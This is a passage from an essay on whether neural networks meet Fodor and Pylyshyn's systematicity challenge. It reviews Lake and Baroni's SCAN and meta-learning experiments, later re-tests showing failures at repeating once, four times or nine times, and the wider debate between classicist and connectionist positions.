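The opposing case is that the network uses no single procedure to add. The same essay acknowledges that the word "mechanism" covers several interacting mechanisms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature that adds 6 and 9 is separate from the one that adds 9 and 9, and the tracing does not show that a model with one must have the other. A rule for addition also gives no reason to expect more errors when a column adds up to 9 or when the shorter number comes first.

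A defender of rules can reply that the column method also rests on 200 separately learned cases, and that people make more mistakes on some sums than on others. This reply works better for adding within a token or a column, where models reuse the same parts in many settings, than for carrying. A person who loses track of a carry can redo the sum on paper with the same method, but a model that estimates the carry potential needs greater precision the longer the run of nines.

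To answer the 1988 argument in the way Vegner and colleagues describe, a network would have to behave systematically without systematic representations, and these models do not. Where researchers found an approximate mechanism, they also found the mistakes that mechanism would produce. Classicists can take this as support, but they also have to explain how Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ordinary text without being given columns or rules, learned a way of adding that it uses for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

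## Lake and Baroni's trained systematicity, and whether it answers the 1988 argument

Llama 3.1 8B learned a way of adding that also works for months, though nobody set out to teach it one. The psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni trained a network specifically to be systematic, and they wrote in 2023 that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their tasks use words and colours instead of sums, but part of the dispute over their result is about numbers. They trained the network to repeat things two to eight times, and critics tested whether it could repeat something once or nine times.

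### Commands that networks could not combine

Lake and Baroni first found that recurrent networks failed to generalize systematically. For *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), they built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, which a network has to turn into actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. The best networks trained on a random four-fifths of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right, but the parts of those commands had appeared many times in training. When the training commands took at most 22 actions and the test commands took 24 to 48, the best networks got 20.8% right. When training included "jump" only by itself, along with many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", the best networks got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. The network they examined had formed a code for "jump" that was unlike its codes for "walk" and "run",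 so what it had learned about those verbs didn't carry over.

The networks did much better when "turn left" replaced "jump", probably because turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". The best network got about 90% right. Yet one of these networks could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which is the sort of gap a punctate mind would have. Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn general rules if it were trained in many environments with similar rules.

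### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to train a standard transformer of about 1.4 million weights to generalize systematically, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They call their method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn.

The network trains on 100,000 small languages generated by a program. Each has four words that name colours and three function words that operate on the colours next to them. The network receives 14 examples from a language and a question as one input, and must answer with a row of colours. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, then moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. Memorising the meaning of "dax" doesn't help, so the weights have to store a way of working out meanings from examples.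 Lake and Baroni then freeze the weights and test the network on a new language.

In their main test language, one word means "repeat three times". The examples include some like these:

- dax → RED
- zup → YELLOW
- dax fep → RED RED RED

The question might be "zup fep". The network has to infer from "dax fep" that "fep" triples the colour before it, find that "zup" is yellow, and answer YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. In the examples, "zup" occurs only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN. In Marcus's terms, "fep" is an operation over a variable. It turns *x* into *xxx* for any colour *x*, including one that the examples never show repeated.

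The other two function words rearrange colours. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so if "wif" is green, "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so if "lug" is blue, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

### People, the trained network and GPT-4

Lake and Baroni gave the same language to 25 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't need to remember them. Goodale and Mascarenhas report GPT-4's score from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material.

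| | Correct answers, % | Correct when the answer was longer than any example, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7 | 72.5 |
| Trained transformer, answers drawn at random from its probabilities | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Trained transformer, likeliest answer | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | – |
| Transformer trained only on the 14 examples | 0 | 0 |

The practice clearly made a great difference, since a transformer of the same design got nothing right in any of ten runs without it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would do.

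The trained transformer's similarity to people is less impressive than it looks. The network's scores come from the most systematic of ten runs. Lake and Baroni also gave it the correct answer to only 80% of the practice questions. For the other 20% they supplied mistakes of the kinds people make, such as treating "fep" as the name of a colour. They chose these proportions to match the human scores, so a network that learned its training data well would be right about as often as people were.

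Lake and Baroni also scored several models on how well they predicted the participants' individual answers, with scores closer to zero being better. Their network scored −358.1, about the same as the −357.2 of a symbolic model that knew the correct rules and made human-like slips. The network did clearly better than the symbolic model on a second task, in which 29 other people guessed what seven commands meant without seeing any examples. It had practised on some participants' guesses and then predicted those of the rest.

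Practice also solved part of SCAN. Lake and Baroni repeatedly shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk" during training, and the error rate on new "jump" commands fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. On commands that need longer sequences of actions, the network still got every one wrong. Lake and Baroni reply that this is a failure of productivity, which is largely separate from systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definitions support them.

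### The 2026 re-test

In June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas published a re-test of a network that Lake and Baroni had trained and released. They chose the version trained only on correct answers, because it generalised best. They kept the main test language and its examples, generated 100 new questions at random, and tested each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 perfectly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

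One question the network sometimes got wrong has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Dax blicket zup" is RED YELLOW RED and "zup fep" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" reverses the order of these two parts, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network was right in 46% of 4,320 trials. In another 24% it answered RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED, which would be correct if "blicket" applied to everything after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this as a possible reading, although in the examples "blicket" appears only between two single words. Some of the network's wrong answers to the 100 questions may also come from defensible readings.

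Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this question with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network gets right. They compare the network to a person who understands one sentence about introductions but not another. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier question is six yellows, so a network that put the colours in the wrong order would still get it right.

Better evidence comes from changing only the colours. In the question above, the network was right 62% of the time when "zup" was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. If the network were applying a rule, the colour would make no difference. Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be the cause, so Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them. The overall score rose to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still much lower than for the other colours, at 41%. The change in scores also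 shows that the network is sensitive to the order of the examples, which has no bearing on the answer.

### Repeating once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat *n* times". The network could learn the new meaning if *n* was between 2 and 8, though it did worse as *n* grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to repeat it once, which leaves it unchanged. Outside the range from 2 to 8, it often could not even copy an answer already given in the examples.

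The range matches the practice languages, in which every function word produced between two and eight colours. The re-test therefore tests extrapolation over numbers. It contains no numerals, but the network has to carry over the length of one row of colours to another. A person who sees that "dax fep" is nine reds will answer "zup fep" with nine yellows, unless she miscounts. For the network, the rule "a function word gives two to eight colours" fitted every practice language, just as quus fits every sum of numbers below 57.

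Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, studied how this happens by training their own copy of the transformer and also testing the released ones. When they supplied the correct first eight colours of a longer answer, their network ended the answer there with a probability of at least 98%. It had learned to stop at that point whatever the rule required. When a function word should have produced one colour, the network mostly wrote two. Colour words had always stood for one colour during training, and with these it wrote one colour when two were needed. Given examples that together imply that "dax" means BLUE YELLOW, it could reproduce all of them, but it gave a single colour when asked for "dax" alone.

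The failure at four is harder to excuse, because four lies inside the range. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of rules, one of which left out all function words that produce four colours. The network trained on that mixture did not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included three and five. It had presumably produced four colours in a row in other answers, for example when a question contained two function words that each produce two. A network that treated the count as a quantity should have handled four, so this one probably learned something closer to a separate pattern for each count. A network trained with all the counts from two to eight equally common struggled to generalise at all.

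### Failures inside the practised range

Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures. They wrote in 2023 that their method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, but does not automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. Irie and Lake repeat the point in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). They argue that networks have often failed because nobody trained them on the ability that critics then tested. They concede that practice has limits, and that a network trained to solve some problems step by step will probably not do so for very different ones.

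The concession covers repeating once or nine times, but it does not obviously cover failures on questions like those in practice. Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy on new questions fell from 98.4% for two-word questions to 64.5% for eight-word ones, all within the practised lengths. They also tested two function words together. One, *f*, swaps what stands on either side of it, and the other, *g*, leaves the order alone. The examples made both meanings clear and showed the two words combined, but the network almost never answered correctly when they alternated, as in *f*, *g*, *f*, getting 0% right in one arrangement and 2.6% in another.

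Yet when Willkomm and colleagues asked the inner part of the question separately, and then the outer part with the inner answer filled in, the network got both right at least 98.8% of the time. When asked the whole question with the pattern *f*, *g*, *f*, it usually answered as if all three words were *f*. This is like someone who can do each step of 20 − 5 + 3 − 1 but answers 11 because she subtracts every time.

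This failure is strong evidence against a systematic rule, but it may also reflect a lack of space for intermediate steps. The network succeeds once the inner answer is filled in, which helps it as pencil and paper help a person. Willkomm and colleagues point out that the network answers *f*, *f*, *f* perfectly, though that question is just as long. But the answer is all the colours in reverse order, so the network can get it right without working through the steps. Nobody has tested whether the network would get the mixed questions right after practising writing out the steps itself.

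The same experiments also explain why Lake and Baroni could report that their network learned some rules it had never practised. When Willkomm and colleagues combined familiar parts into new rules, the network answered 95% of questions about them correctly, nearly as many as for practised rules. When they changed a feature that was the same in every practice language, such as the position of the function word, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%. They conclude that the network recombines structures it has practised and does not work out rules from the examples.

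### Would people do better?

The comparison with people remains incomplete. Lake and Baroni's participants answered only ten questions, and nobody seems to have given people the questions on which the network later failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the network's pattern and would easily repeat something four times. They argue that Lake and Baroni should have checked this before announcing that they had met the challenge. Willkomm and colleagues also say that human performance on their tests is unknown, and that their results therefore don't refute the claim that the network makes mistakes where people do.

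People would surely find it easy to repeat something once or nine times. It is less clear how they would do on long questions with several function words, since participants got nearly a fifth of the original questions wrong. A fair comparison would also have to separate slips from misunderstandings, for example by letting people check their answers.

The available human data on related tasks are more favourable to Lake and Baroni. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) tested people on combining visual functions whose order matters, and a transformer that had practised as Lake and Baroni's had came close to human accuracy. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that people and networks with this kind of practice both learn rules better when related examples come in blocks than when they are mixed together. Both papers, though,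 tested networks on tasks like those the networks had practised.

### Can practice answer the argument?

Goodale and Mascarenhas think the 1988 challenge would stand even if the network had passed every test, because the challenge was to explain why minds are systematic. They say Lake and Baroni never show how their training guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it where it appears. They also see a tension in the project's aims, because the network that best predicted human answers was trained on human answers, mistakes included. If the goal is to imitate people, they argue, it is not the goal Fodor and Pylyshyn set.

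Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also hold that the challenge is unmet, but they think a training method that reliably made networks systematic would meet it. In their view, Lake and Baroni's method is not reliable enough.

Woydt and colleagues' evidence includes a language in which "fep" means "twice" and "gazzer" means "three times". The only example with "fep" is a colour word followed by "gazzer fep", and its answer has six colours. Other examples show that "gazzer" triples a colour, so a person can work out that "fep" must double it. The network often treated "fep" as if it meant "three times", and answered only 41% of the questions in this language correctly. Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of the 200 languages in Lake and Baroni's validation set used combinations of function words that had already occurred in training, differing at most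 in their labels. They think that a network needs to check its guesses about the rules against the examples and correct them, which Lake and Baroni's cannot do because it answers immediately. They see promising progress in models trained to reason in writing.

Neither Lake nor Baroni seems to have published a reply to the re-tests. The fullest recent statement of Lake's side is *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which does not discuss the failures at one, four and nine. In it, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that classicists inferred symbols in the mind from what people can do, and that because networks can now do similar things, those abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols. They rely more on large language models than on Lake and Baroni's small network. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes,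 a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

Griffiths and colleagues also deny that people meet the classical standard. Both people and language models, for example, are worse at judging an argument's logic when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. If human thought is only roughly systematic, a network that practises symbolic tasks may be a better model of it than a perfect symbol system. They still see a gap between networks and people, but think it is smaller than ever.

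Griffiths and colleagues think symbols still belong in the description of the problem a system solves, but that networks may give a better account of how the system solves it. They take this distinction between problem and process from the vision scientist David Marr. The rules of addition, for example, define the right answer to a sum, but a person or a network might reach that answer by some other process.

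The two sides are partly answering different questions. Griffiths and colleagues ask whether systematic behaviour shows that the mind uses symbols, while Goodale and Mascarenhas ask what explains the behaviour. One could accept that behaviour alone is poor evidence for symbols and also that Lake and Baroni have not explained the behaviour. The re-tests matter to both questions because, if a network does not behave as people do, its success can't undermine the inference from human behaviour to symbols, and there is less for its training to explain.

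Reliable practice could in principle explain why all adults are systematic, if every child gets enough of it. Lake and Baroni point out that pre-school children seem able to combine functions and infants do not, and that people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics. The explanation therefore fits arithmetic well. But Lake and Baroni's network trained on 100,000 artificial languages, which is nothing like a child's experience. Irie and Lake say they know of no successful network of this kind that has learned from anything like what a child experiences.

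The explanation must also account for where the practice material gets its structure. All 100,000 languages were systematic because a program with explicit rules generated them. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks show these abilities only after training on material from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. People made those systems, so a connectionist who relies on practice has to explain how languages and number systems became systematic before people had systematic minds. Classicists have a simpler answer, but they still have to explain where the mind's own symbols came from.

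Willkomm and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to train Lake and Baroni's network on a wider range of languages. Its failure to combine *f* and *g* might then disappear permanently, or it might reappear in the next combination left out of training. The second result would mean that training adds to the structures the network can handle without enabling it to derive new ones.
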